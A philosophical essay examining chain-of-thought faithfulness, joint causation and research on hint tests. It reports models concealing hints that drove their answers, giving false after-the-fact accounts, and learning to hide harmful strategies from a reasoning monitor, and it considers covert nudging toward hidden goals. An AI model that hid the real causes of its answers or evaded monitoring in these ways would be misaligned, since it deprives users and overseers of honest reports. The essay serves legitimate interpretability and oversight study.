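A weakness of definitions based on sufficiency is that they can count irrelevant facts as causes. Sosa and Tooley (1993), in *Causation*, show that if a cause is anything that guarantees the effect given the other conditions and the laws of nature, then almost any fact qualifies. Suppose the user typed the question on a Tuesday. The conditional "if the day is Tuesday, the text contains a 13" is true simply because the text contains a 13 anyway. If we add that conditional to the other conditions, then "it is Tuesday", together with those conditions and the laws, implies that the answer is 30, so Tuesday counts as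 a cause. Sosa and Tooley are criticizing a simpler definition than Mackie's, but the lesson applies to anyone listing the joint causes of a model's answer. Asking the question again on Wednesday and getting the same answer rules out Tuesday more easily than reasoning about which conditions guarantee the answer.

### Partial causes and partial descriptions

In *Causal Relations* (1967, reprinted in Sosa and Tooley), Donald Davidson argues that Mill confused the cause with the description of the cause. In one example, someone says that a match lit because it was struck. An objector replies that the striking was only part of the cause, because the match also had to be dry and there had to be oxygen. Davidson answers that this match was dry and had oxygen around it, so the striking was already the striking of a dry match in oxygen, even though the speaker mentioned neither condition. Mill's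 own example was a man who died because his foot slipped on a ladder, and Mill thought the man's weight was a further part of the cause. Davidson says that if the man weighed 12 stone, his fall was the fall of a 12-stone man whether or not anyone mentions his weight.

This works well for a language model's weights. The model uses its weights to process the written 13, so someone who says that this processing helped produce the 30 has not left out a separate event in which the weights contributed.

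The silent addition is a harder case. Davidson contrasts the match with the murder of Caesar, who died of more wounds than Brutus inflicted. Brutus's stab was only part of the cause, and describing it more fully would not add the other conspirators' stabs. If the model writes the 13 in its fifth step and silently adds the legs only later, as it computes the 30, these are two events at different times, so the silent addition looks like another conspirator's stab. But if we take the cause to be the single computation that outputs the 30, then the use of the 13 and the silent sum are both parts of it, and a text that mentions only the 13 partially describes one event. Which view is right depends on how one divides a computation into events, and Davidson's essay doesn't settle that.

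Either way, a partial description can be true. Davidson adds that the more fully a cause is described, the easier it is to show that it was enough for the effect, and the harder it is to show that it was necessary. A complete record of the network's activity would let a reader derive the 30, but it would include much that could have been different without changing the answer. "The hypotenuse is 13" picks out something that made a difference, even though a reader can't derive the silent 17 from it.

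### Having a reason and acting on it

A description still has to name something that had an effect. Davidson's central observation in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) is that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. A clerk might know that a walk would be good for his health but take one only to avoid a phone call. Both reasons would make sense of the walk, so that can't be what distinguishes the one he acted on. Davidson concluded that the reason someone acted on is the one that caused the action.

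A model that writes out a correct derivation but takes its answer of 30 from memory is in the clerk's position. The derivation is a good reason for the answer, but the model did not give the answer for that reason. This failure makes people want to require that the stated reasoning be the only cause of the answer. A much weaker requirement, that the stated reasoning be among the causes, would also catch it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* summarises the argument as saying that people have many reasons for what they do but "only one of them" is why they did it. The argument works without "only". It depends on the difference between reasons a person acts on and reasons the person has but doesn't act on, and the clerk could have gone out for both of the reasons in the example.

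Some philosophers deny that this difference has to be causal. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks that Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have each answered Davidson without appealing to causes. He still defends the causal view, because people do what they have reason to do so often that it would be a staggering coincidence if the reasons weren't causing it. That argument is less convincing for language models. The same training could give a model both the right answer and the habit of writing a derivation that fits it, so the two would agree even if the derivation had no effect on the answer. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that the model used its stated reasons, and an experimenter has to edit the derivation to test whether it did.

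### Why nothing meets the literal requirement

No language model's answer meets the sole-cause requirement taken literally. The weights and the prompt always contribute, and so does sampling, the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities. If "30" has a probability of 0.9 as the next token, about one run in ten will continue the same text differently. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but the rule for picking still contributes to the result. Even designs that pass the model's code to a separate interpreter don't meet the requirement, because the interpreter also helps cause the output.

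If stated reasoning had to be the only cause of an answer to count as faithful, an ideally candid model would fail, and so would a model that copied its answer from a hint and made up a derivation. The requirement therefore can't be used to tell the two apart.

Defenders of the only-cause requirement can reply that they never meant to exclude every other cause. Bao and colleagues, for example, held the question and the model constant when they wrote of an "only cause". The best revision is to exclude only rival reasons. A background condition, such as a working computer, lets the model reach an answer, while a rival reason pushes it towards a particular answer in a way that the stated reasoning leaves out. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" is added to the triangle prompt, and a model may copy the 32 without mentioning where it came from.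 The lengths of the legs and the false line are both in the prompt and both affect the answer, but the revised requirement forbids only the unmentioned use of the false line.

This seems much closer to what people want, but it is hard to distinguish background causes from rival causes without appealing to what the inquirer happens to care about.

One proposal is to treat as background whatever stays the same from case to case. Mackie uses the term "causal field" for the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. If the question is why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, the answer may be a dose of radiation. If the question is why he developed it when other men who received the same dose did not, the radiation is part of the field and can't be the answer. Mackie admits that where to put the boundary is in general arbitrary. Likewise, a model's weights are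 background if someone asks why it answered 30 to one question and 40 to the next, but they are the cause if someone asks why two models answered the same question differently. The test also treats some of the worst cases as background. If a shop's chatbot has a standing instruction to recommend the shop's own brand, that instruction counts as background because it is the same in every conversation, although an auditor would look for it first.

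The distinction between lasting states and events also doesn't separate background conditions from causes. Mill rejected it as a rule for picking causes, and it fails here because a memorised answer is both a lasting state of the weights and a rival reason for the model's answer.

A better test is to change the factor and see what happens to the answer. Cutting the power stops the model from answering at all, while changing the false line to end in 31 may change the answer to 31. An experimenter can therefore distinguish factors that steer the model between answers from those that merely enable it to answer, without considering anybody's interests. But steering alone is too broad a criterion, because changing a leg from 12 to 9 also steers the answer, and there the model is just solving the problem it was given. The legs are harmless because the stated reasoning mentions them and shows how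 they lead to the answer.

The silent addition is a borderline case. It affects the answer, since a silent 18 would have produced 31. But it doesn't favor 30 on its own, and the last step of the text does include 5 + 12 + 13, though it never mentions 17. Whether that represents the silent sum well enough may depend on the reader's purpose. Someone checking the model's arithmetic may want to know where the 17 came from, while someone who only needs to know how much fencing to buy for a triangular flower bed won't.

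So inquirers' interests determine the choice of alternatives and the level of detail, and the rest depends on the facts. Mackie similarly thinks his causal field is usually definite enough to show which evidence is irrelevant. The repaired requirement is therefore usable, but it no longer requires a sole cause. It allows any number of causes, as long as none that steers the answer is hidden from the reader.

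### Kim's case for a single explanation

The best philosophical support for exclusivity comes from a debate about minds and brains. Jaegwon Kim's *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989, reprinted in *Supervenience and Mind*, 1993) sets out the principle, as McIntyre quotes it, that "no event can be given more than one complete and independent explanation".

Moore (2016) reconstructs the argument in *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation*. If events in a man's nervous system are sufficient to make him climb a ladder, he would have climbed it whether or not he had the beliefs and desires that people normally cite, so these look causally irrelevant. Kim also holds that an explanation is correct only if it matches a real causal relation. Without a second cause, a second explanation has nothing to match, and Ockham's razor (the rule against assuming more than necessary) removes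 it.

The argument transfers easily to language models, with the network's activity in place of the nervous system and the stated reasoning in place of the beliefs and desires. The activity is enough to produce the 30, so the text about the hypotenuse seems redundant, unless it is the same explanation in other words.

But Kim's principle applies only to complete explanations. Neither the written 13 nor the silent 17 was enough for the answer, so neither is a complete explanation, and the principle doesn't require us to choose between them. It becomes relevant only if something else, such as a memorised 30, would have been enough without the text. Even then, the principle is open to challenge. *Exclusion, overdetermination, and the nature of causation* (2005) argues that its causal version conflicts with genuine cases in which an effect has two sufficient causes.

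"Sufficient" also doesn't imply "whether or not anything else occurred." If a model always takes the most probable token, its prompt and weights are together sufficient for the 30. Yet they produce the 30 by first producing a written 13, and overwriting the 13 changes the answer. A later version of the principle, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, avoids this problem by comparing only causes that occur at the same time. This version doesn't support the sole-cause requirement either, because the 13 is in the text the model processes when it computes the 30, so it is part of the sufficient cause rather than separate from it.

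The word "independent" also leaves room for a second explanation, which Kim allowed in 1989 if it depended on the complete one. For instance, psychologists explain how people recognise a rotated shape by saying that they turn a mental image, and this explanation can be accepted alongside an account of the underlying brain activity. Similarly, "the model used the 13" could be accepted alongside an account of the network activity that makes up using the 13. By 2005 Kim had changed his mind about dependent causes and called them "only a gimmick with no meaning". Moore argues that dependent explanations should be rejected too, at least by those who think that the mind just is the brain. On his stronger principle, a complete account of neural connections during sleep makes it unnecessary to say that someone slept because she was tired. If the same held for language models, it would rule out every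 explanation above the level of network activity, whether accurate or not, so it wouldn't help anyone find out whether a particular piece of stated reasoning is faithful.

Gibb, in *Explanatory Exclusion and Causal Exclusion*, argues that Kim's principle rests on an implausible view of when two explanations are different. A sentence about the 13 and a list of activations are two explanations if a difference in meaning is enough, but they may be only one if explanations of the same events are always the same. Another reply is that the two explain different things, but Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion principle*, find that no standard version of this reply fully succeeds.

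Fuhrmann and Mendonça defend Kim in *Causas Excludentes*. They derive the principle from causal exclusion, and say that a mental property can be relevant to explaining a bodily movement without being causally relevant to it. Applying this defence to stated reasoning would mean accepting that text can explain an answer without causing it, and so giving up the requirement that the text be the cause.

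### Why the shares may not add up

When the prompt and the reasoning both cause the answer, we can sometimes say how much each contributes. In *Of the Composition of Causes* (1859), Mill describes a body that one force pushes north and another pushes east. It ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other, so the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. Suppose the prompt directly raises a model's score for the answer "30" by 2 points and the reasoning raises it by 3, each regardless of the other. Together they raise the score by 5 points, of which the prompt contributes 40% and the reasoning 60%.

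Causes that need each other don't behave like this. Let P be the prompt, C the stated reasoning and A the answer, each with the value 0 or 1, and let

$$C = P, \qquad A = P \wedge C$$

with 0 as the baseline. The prompt produces the reasoning, and the model gives the answer only if both are present. Write A(p, c) for the answer when the prompt is p and the reasoning is c, and C(p) for the reasoning that prompt p would produce. The total effect of the prompt is

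$$A(1, C(1)) - A(0, C(0)) = 1 - 0 = 1$$

The natural direct effect changes the prompt but keeps the reasoning as it would have been at the baseline:

$$A(1, C(0)) - A(0, C(0)) = 0 - 0 = 0$$

The natural indirect effect keeps the prompt at the baseline but supplies the reasoning that the real prompt would have produced:

$$A(0, C(1)) - A(0, C(0)) = 0 - 0 = 0$$

The prompt causes the whole effect, but neither path has any effect on its own. These two quantities are correctly zero because they count only what each path does without the other, and the effect comes entirely from the combination.

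If both paths start switched on instead, switching off either one removes the answer entirely, so each path scores 1 and the sum is 2. Paul and colleagues measure both direct and indirect effects this way, starting from the original question with its own reasoning. A researcher could also switch on the paths one after the other and credit each with the change it makes. The sum is then correct, but whichever path comes second gets all the credit.

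| Way of measuring | Direct path | Mediated path | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on one path from the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off one path from the full case | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Switch on the direct path, then the mediated path | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch on the mediated path, then the direct path | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley split | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The last row uses a method Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. It averages what each contributor adds on joining, across every order in which the contributors could join. Here each contributor gets one half.

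Shapley shares always add up to the total, but only because Shapley assumed they would. He also assumed that contributors with interchangeable roles get equal shares, which is a reasonable rule for dividing money but not a finding about the network. The split also depends on the list of contributors. Suppose the reasoning consists of two steps and the answer needs both of them as well as the prompt. If a researcher counts the steps separately, each of the three contributors gets a third, and the direct path's share drops from a half to a third though the model hasn't changed. An equal split between two paths also doesn't show that both were needed, because the shares are still one half each when either path alone would have been enough (A = P OR C).

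The claim that "60% of the answer came from the reasoning" may therefore have no meaning until someone specifies a baseline, a list of contributors and a rule for dividing credit among them. The claim that the reasoning was a cause is easier to defend, because in the example the model doesn't reach the answer when the reasoning is removed.

### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 has joint causes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced two parallel paths through the network. One estimated the sum's approximate size, using features that respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other computed the exact last digit from the 6 and the 9. The estimate alone leaves several possible sums, and a last digit of 5 fits 85 as well as 95, so the model needed both paths to get the right answer.

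The model, however, claimed to have carried the 1. Barez and colleagues group this case with other hidden shortcuts, whose explanations they describe as "lossy, not false". That label doesn't fit the claim about carrying, because leaving words out of a true description of the two paths could never produce "I carried the 1". It would fit if the model had said only that it worked out the last digit from 6 and 9, which is true but incomplete.

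Barez and colleagues allow a faithful explanation to be an idealised model of the computation, so they could say that carrying is a simplified picture of what the two paths achieve together. But even a simplified picture has to correspond to something. If the model carried a 1, some state in the network should act as the carried 1, and blocking it should turn 95 into 85. In the traced computation, the difference between 85 and 95 came from the estimate of the sum's size instead.

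The tracing relies on a simplified stand-in for the network, which could have missed a carrying step. The model also gave its account only when asked afterwards, so unlike reasoning stated before an answer, the account could not have influenced the 95. Still, if the tracing is right, the account is false however many causes the answer had. A model that reported both the estimate and the last digit would have described two joint causes accurately, and there would be no reason to call its account unfaithful.

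## How many of the causes an explanation must mention

Suppose a model answers 30 partly because it wrote "the hypotenuse is 13" and partly because of something it never wrote down. The written step is accurate and contributed to the answer, so a critic can object only to what the text leaves out. How serious that objection is depends on how much an explanation has to include.

David Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. One of his examples is a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Each of these has causes of its own, so nobody could list the whole history, and every explanation anyone gives is partial. Someone who mentions only the tyre has still explained the crash to some extent.

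On this view, the written 13 helps explain the 30 even if the text never mentions that the model silently added the legs. A derivation that had no effect on the answer explains nothing. But the view is too permissive to be the whole standard, because a text would still count as an explanation if it gave only a step that slightly influenced the answer and left out a hint that almost entirely determined it.

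### Why this answer rather than that one

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind, which narrows down the causes worth mentioning. Lewis explains that he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because a university in Melbourne invited him. His liking for places with good friends and good philosophy was also a cause of the trip, but it would equally have been a cause of a trip to any of the other three. Peter Lipton turned this idea into a condition in 1990. Under his condition, an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second.

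When an answer has joint causes, the question someone asks helps determine which cause is relevant. Claude 3.5 Haiku needed both a rough estimate and an exact last digit to add 36 and 59. The last digit explains why it answered 95 rather than 94, and the estimate explains why it answered 95 rather than 85.

Contrasts also show which omissions are bad. In the triangle example, the false line gives the perimeter as 32 cm. A model that copies the 32 can still write that the perimeter is the sum of all the sides. That step may have contributed to the answer, but the model would also have written it if it had answered 30. Only the false line explains why the answer is 32 rather than 30, and the text omits that the 32 came from there.

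The method is limited because a user who reads a single answer may have no particular alternative in mind, and because several causes can all favour the answer over the alternative. A researcher who plants a hint knows what the model answers without it, so she can use that answer as the alternative.

### What the hint tests found

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they rearranged the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for new questions, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

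In another version, the prompt suggested a wrong answer. One question asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. It is, because footballers call the penalty area the eighteen-yard box. When the prompt suggested it was implausible, the model wrote that shooting from outside the eighteen "is not a common phrase in soccer". This explanation omitted the suggestion and made a false claim about football. But the false claim may have helped produce the answer, in which case the explanation accurately described the last stage of the process and left out what started it.

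Those models are long out of date. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested newer models trained to reason at length before answering. They added a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and checked whether a model that adopted the hinted answer acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The models acknowledged the hint less often on harder questions and when the prompt implied that it came from an illicit source.

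Lindsey and colleagues traced a model's computation in a case of this kind. Their prompt posed a trigonometry problem and added that the answer was 4. The model wrote that a cosine was 0.8 and went on to reach 4. They found that the model had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

### All the important causes, but not every computation

For Barez and colleagues, omissions like these make stated reasoning unfaithful. The 2026 version of their paper sets out four criteria:

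- Causal relevance: each step matters to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its negation and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer depends on the reasoning and not on an ulterior motive.
- Completeness: the reasoning discloses all the critical causes.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows proper standards, such as those of logic.

Together, the criteria require the text to identify all the causally important factors, though not every computation, and to describe correctly how these factors relate to one another. Whether an explanation meets the criteria therefore depends on which factors count as important, and Barez and colleagues don't give a threshold.

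The paper says that soundness isn't a strict requirement for faithfulness, since a model can reason incorrectly and report this faithfully. But it then calls all four criteria, including soundness, jointly necessary. These statements contradict each other, and the first is the better one.

In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Barez and colleagues did not include this exception. They called stated reasoning faithful if it was both "procedurally correct" and an accurate reflection of how the model decided. They also wrote that the intermediate steps in the trigonometry problem had little causal impact on the answer, whereas in 2026 they write that the model produced the 0.8 in order to land on 4. Under the revised account, the written 0.8 could have contributed to the answer, which would make the hint and the step parts of one causal chain. They have also become more cautious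 about how many papers depend on faithfulness. In 2025 they counted 244 of 1,000 papers as treating stated reasoning as a way to interpret models, while the later figure of 21.7% covers only those that rest a central claim on it. Among papers on autonomous systems, the share fell from 63% (17 of 27) to 38% (14 of 37).

The most important change for joint causes concerns shortcuts, such as a memorised pattern that lets a model reach an answer without the full procedure. The heading for these was "Unfaithful Illogical Shortcuts" in 2025 and is "Latent Shortcuts" in 2026. A table in the 2026 version describes the resulting text as "lossy, not false" and useful once someone has validated it, but calls text that rationalises a hint "actively misleading".

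Both texts omit a cause, so the difference must lie in whether the stated steps contributed to the answer. Barez and colleagues say that when a model takes a shortcut, the answer may still depend on the written steps. If it does, the steps are joint causes, and the text is true but incomplete. If a hint determined the answer by itself, the text presents a process that didn't produce it. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't match the two headings. A model that recalls its answer of 30 entirely from memory and writes out Pythagoras without using it has taken a shortcut, yet its text is misleading. If a hint merely tipped a model towards an answer for which it also had good reasons, its text is lossy. Their category of shortcuts even includes competition mathematics in which models inserted nonsensical steps and still reached the right answer, and it is hard to call such steps "not false".

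Even a lossy text is unfaithful on their definition if what it lost was important, because completeness is one of the necessary criteria.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

The main reply to the hint tests is that they don't separate incomplete explanations from inaccurate ones. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a network does many things at once, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to compress and select. An explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without misdescribing anything. They argue that the omission doesn't prove the stated reasoning unfaithful, but they don't claim that all stated reasoning is faithful.

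They first reproduced the usual result with three small models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The hint pointed to a randomly chosen option that the model had not picked before. It was presented as a Stanford professor's opinion, as metadata in the prompt, or as black squares marking an option. When a model switched to the hinted option, its stated reasoning didn't mention the hint at least 80% of the time. With metadata or black squares, the reasoning almost never mentioned it.

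They then put these supposedly unfaithful texts through two other tests. The first replaces the whole reasoning with three dots, and a text passes if the answer changes. In many settings more than 20% of the texts passed, and as many as 60% did for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. The second test trains the model to unlearn one written step, then asks the question again without any stated reasoning. A text passes if unlearning any single step changes the answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could evaluate passed on every dataset and with every hint. Gemma-3-4B's texts passed the first test more often than Llama's and the second less often.

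These results conflict with the hint tests less than Zaman and Srivastava suggest, because the tests measure different things. Replacing the text with dots shows whether the text influenced the answer. The unlearning test shows whether what the model knows about a step also supports its answer when it writes no reasoning. Neither shows whether the text mentioned the other causes. A model that adjusts a calculation to reach a hinted 42 and then copies the number from its own text would easily pass the dots test. The results do rule out the claim that these texts were mostly decorative, but a single passing step is weak evidence for anything more.

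Their second argument uses repeated sampling. If the model mentions the hint in some runs, they reason, its silence in the others may be due to selection. They drew 128 samples per question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. If n samples remain and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k samples mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

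averaged over questions. With the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With metadata or black squares, more samples hardly helped.

A user normally sees one text, not sixteen. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its runs, independently each time, has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen. A model can therefore score high even if most of the texts users read don't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava reply to a related worry, that the measure just picks out lucky runs, by arguing that luck would raise the scores similarly for every hint. But the size of the rise depends on the starting rate. If a model mentions the metadata in 0.2% of runs, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen attempts is only about 3%, which would look flat on a graph.

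The language model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint also made errors. Zaman and Srivastava report that it agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If all three figures describe the same sample, the judge wrongly reports a mention in about one in ten of the texts that have none. Over sixteen random attempts, such a judge would give a model that never mentioned the hint a score of about 0.83. The flat scores for the other hints suggest that the judge made fewer such errors on those hints. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots and unlearning tests on texts without any of the hint's words and got the same results, but this check doesn't cover the sampling scores.

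The third argument is the strongest. It rests on measurements of the hint's direct and indirect effects on the probability of the hinted answer. The direct effect is the change from adding the hint while keeping the reasoning that the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is the change from leaving the hint out but supplying reasoning that the model wrote under its influence without mentioning it. With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for every small model and dataset. The reasoning thus passed on the hint's influence without mentioning it, both by raising the probability of the hinted answer and by lowering that of the other options. The direct effect was usually larger with metadata, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was usually larger with the black squares.

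Some of the tests were repeated on a compressed Llama-3.3-70B and on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. The indirect effect was again above zero in several settings, but it was negative for Qwen when the hint was in metadata. The reasoning Qwen wrote with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed. When Qwen still gave that answer with the hint present, the metadata must have led it there despite its reasoning, so "incomplete" seems too weak a criticism of that reasoning.

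Barez and colleagues cite this work and accept that hint tests may overstate the problem, but reply that "any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains a dangerous risk". Both sides agree that a text can contribute to an answer and still omit something that changed it, but they disagree about whether to call this "unfaithful". They also disagree about which omissions compression can excuse. Compression explains why a text leaves out most causes, but not why it should leave out the one that changed the answer. In a hint test, that cause is by design the hint, which made the model change its original answer.

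### The comparison with people

nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, makes a simpler objection. A person's decision can depend on a huge number of factors, some of which the person isn't aware of, and it might take an enormous number of words to list them. Nobody expects a human explanation to include them all, so it is unclear why anyone should expect this of a language model.

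The post also criticises tests that check whether the answer depends on the text alone. Imagine that an experimenter asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice. You hear yourself say, "Everyone in France speaks Italian, and the language most commonly spoken in Paris is...", and then you get your voice back. If you truthfully say "French", the experimenter records you as unfaithful because your answer didn't follow from "your" reasoning. A model whose reasoning an experimenter has corrupted is in the same position. A test that rewards "Italian" rewards a model for following the text even when the text contradicts what the model has learned.

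nostalgebraist's post first described the Turpin study as a test of the same kind, in which the reasoning stayed roughly constant while the answers varied. After a reader objected, the author added a note that this account was wrong. In fact the reasoning changed to suit the biased answer, as the Rooney example shows.

Barez and colleagues give three reasons to expect more of models than of people. Others can use evidence such as official documents to cross-examine people who make critical decisions, while users often take a model's reasoning at face value. Training can separate a model's real thoughts from what it says, even by accident, and people don't normally go through training like this. Finally, researchers can inspect a model's activations, but it is wrong to inspect people's thoughts without their consent.

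The second reason is the most persuasive. The first shows that users need other checks, but they would need those even if the model were faithful. The third shows only that researchers could enforce a higher standard if there were a reason to have one. The comparison with people also justifies fewer omissions than it seems to, because human institutions tolerate most omissions but forbid a few. Nobody asks a doctor to list everything that influenced a prescription, but most patients would want to know if the drug's manufacturer had paid her.

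### Small pushes along the way

Paul B, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*, suggest that models seldom mention hints because doing so rarely helps them reach an answer, not because they are hiding them. Training rewards correct answers, so the model writes what helps it reach them. It may write that the hexadecimal number 66666 is 419,430, because it can't reliably work this out without writing it down, and then use the result later. Writing down that a professor favours option B doesn't calculate anything, and the model is unlikely to forget the hint when its whole text is under 500 tokens. Models do tend to mention hints when they reconsider, as in "Wait, the professor suggested answer B", where the mention has a function.

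Paul B and colleagues think that the hint works by slightly influencing the many small choices a model makes as it reasons. Each sentence looks ordinary, but together they shift the answer. In their example, a sentence favouring some answer has a 5% chance of appearing without the hint and a 10% chance with it. If the model has ten independent opportunities to write such a sentence, the chance that it does so at least once rises from 40% to 65%.

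To test this, they took reasoning from R1-Qwen-14B that had ended in the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They copied varying numbers of its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times from each stopping point. The model generally reached the hinted answer more often when they copied more sentences. This fits the indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured.

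The experiment has a weakness, because the researchers chose texts that had ended in the wrong answer. Any reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, hinted or not, would probably make that answer more likely when copied into a new prompt. They have some further evidence that the hint was responsible, because the sentences that most raised the rate of the hinted answer also tended to be those the hint had made more likely. They found a similar pattern in hiring decisions. A candidate's ethnicity and gender affected how often the model wrote that the candidate was too senior for a mid-level role, and whether it went on to say that seniority could be valuable. Those statements then affected the final evaluation.

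If this account is right, many texts that fail the hint tests contain real causes of the answer. The remark about seniority did influence the evaluation of the candidate, but the text omits why the model made that remark about this candidate and not another.

### Why an omission can be worse than a mistake

That last example should worry anyone who relies on reading the text. When a model takes a shortcut, the text can be coherent throughout, and Barez and colleagues say that only examining the model's internals will reveal the failure. By contrast, they note that when a model silently corrects an error, such as a hypotenuse of 16, a reader can find the inconsistency without access to the model.

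Paul B and colleagues ran informal tests of whether other models could find the flaw in reasoning that a hint had influenced. Small models consistently found no flaw. Frontier models of the time often agreed with the flawed reasoning, even though they could easily answer the questions when asked directly. The influenced texts contained fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe", and a simple classifier that counted words could tell them from uninfluenced texts with 65–75% accuracy, where guessing would presumably give about 50%. That accuracy may be useful across thousands of texts, but it is weak evidence about any one of them.

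Training can also lead a model to omit reasons it would otherwise have stated. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which the models' reward depended partly on a monitor that read their reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies. Penalising a model for stating a bad reason gives it an incentive to stop stating that reason, which is easier than to stop acting on it.

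There is a good case that omission is the more dangerous failure for oversight. *Inference-Time-Compute*, a research note on whether reasoning models are more faithful, argues that the risks of scheming, sabotage and other deceptive behaviour would fall if models reliably described the main factors behind their decisions.

The reply is that a model can do only a limited amount without writing it down. Paul B and colleagues argue that to nudge a sentence towards a hidden goal, the model has to recognise in a single pass through the network that the sentence serves the goal, because planning in the text would give it away. They think this allows some harmful behaviour but not complex scheming. A comment on *ai cot reasoning is often unfaithful*, a discussion of the study by Chen and colleagues, similarly argues that noticing a hint takes almost no reasoning, so models' ability to do it silently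 is weak evidence that they could silently plan to deceive their developers. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, accordingly tested instead whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, and concluded that it might.

This reply reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a simple bias doesn't require a plan. Paul B and colleagues themselves imagine a model that advises a government and secretly wants to provoke conflicts. It could slightly favour a tariff in one answer and a military exercise in another, giving a respectable argument each time. Over many decisions, these nudges could have large effects.

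### Where measurement stands

Hint tests have become harder to use. They count only cases in which the hint changes the answer, and a model that usually ignores hints produces few of them. Paul B and colleagues cite results from Chua and Evans in which hints shifted DeepSeek-R1's answers only 4–15% of the time. A thousand hinted questions would yield 40 to 150 usable cases, and these may not be typical of how the model reasons.

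The rates also depend heavily on the hints. Chua and Evans found that R1 mentioned them 59% of the time, compared with 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, mentioned them 7% of the time. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Even a high rate would not show that a model's explanations are faithful. Barez and colleagues point out that a model that mentions the hint may still write other steps that had no effect, or leave out other important causes. The test would miss these problems because it only checks whether the model mentions the hint that the researcher planted.

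An alternative is to measure what the text does for its reader. An explanation makes a model simulatable if an observer who reads it can predict the model's answers. Researchers can give the observer related questions and compare predictions made with and without the explanation. The normalized simulatability gain is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

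where a is the proportion of correct predictions. If an explanation raises this from 60% to 70%, the gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.40, or 25%. If the explanation misleads the observer, the gain is negative.

This measure suits answers with joint causes because it doesn't require the text to be the only cause or to list every cause, and the researcher need not know in advance what the text leaves out. But a good score shows only that the text helped predict the answers to the test questions. Suppose a shop's chatbot explains each recommendation by the product's durability but secretly favours the shop's own brand. If the shop's products are also the most durable in every test question, an observer can predict the recommendations very well from the explanations. The omission would show up only in a question where a rival's product lasts longer. Zaman and Srivastava similarly note that a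 text can be detailed enough for an observer to reproduce the answer and still not mention the hint.

### A rule for which omissions matter

One possible rule, which builds on the idea behind this measure, is that an omission matters when knowing the missing cause would change what a reader predicts or permits. This would make "causally important" more specific in the criterion of Barez and colleagues, and it can be tested on the cases above.

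In easy cases, we can decide whether an explanation must mention a cause by asking whether learning about it would change what readers expect of the model. Learning that the model silently added 5 and 12 to get 17 wouldn't change what most readers expect, so the triangle solution can leave this out. But if they learned that the model chose an answer because a professor suggested it, they would now predict that a different suggestion would produce a different answer.

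It also gives a plausible result for an example from Barez and colleagues, in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. The diagnosis is correct, and the explanation helps the doctor check it. But the omission still matters, because she would trust the model less with an unusual patient if she knew how it had reached the diagnosis.

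The hiring example shows why the rule has to mention permission. A candidate's ethnicity might change the probability of rejection by only a few percentage points, which would barely affect anyone's prediction about a particular applicant. An employer who learned of this would still want to stop using the model, and might be legally required to. A test based on prediction alone would pass an explanation that left ethnicity out.

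The rule needs three restrictions. The first is that the reader must be a competent person with a legitimate purpose. Otherwise, a model would have to disclose that its answer depended on the number 13, because someone who thinks 13 is unlucky might refuse that answer. This restriction brings back some of the judgement that the rule was meant to replace. It also means that the same explanation can be complete enough for a customer but not for an auditor.

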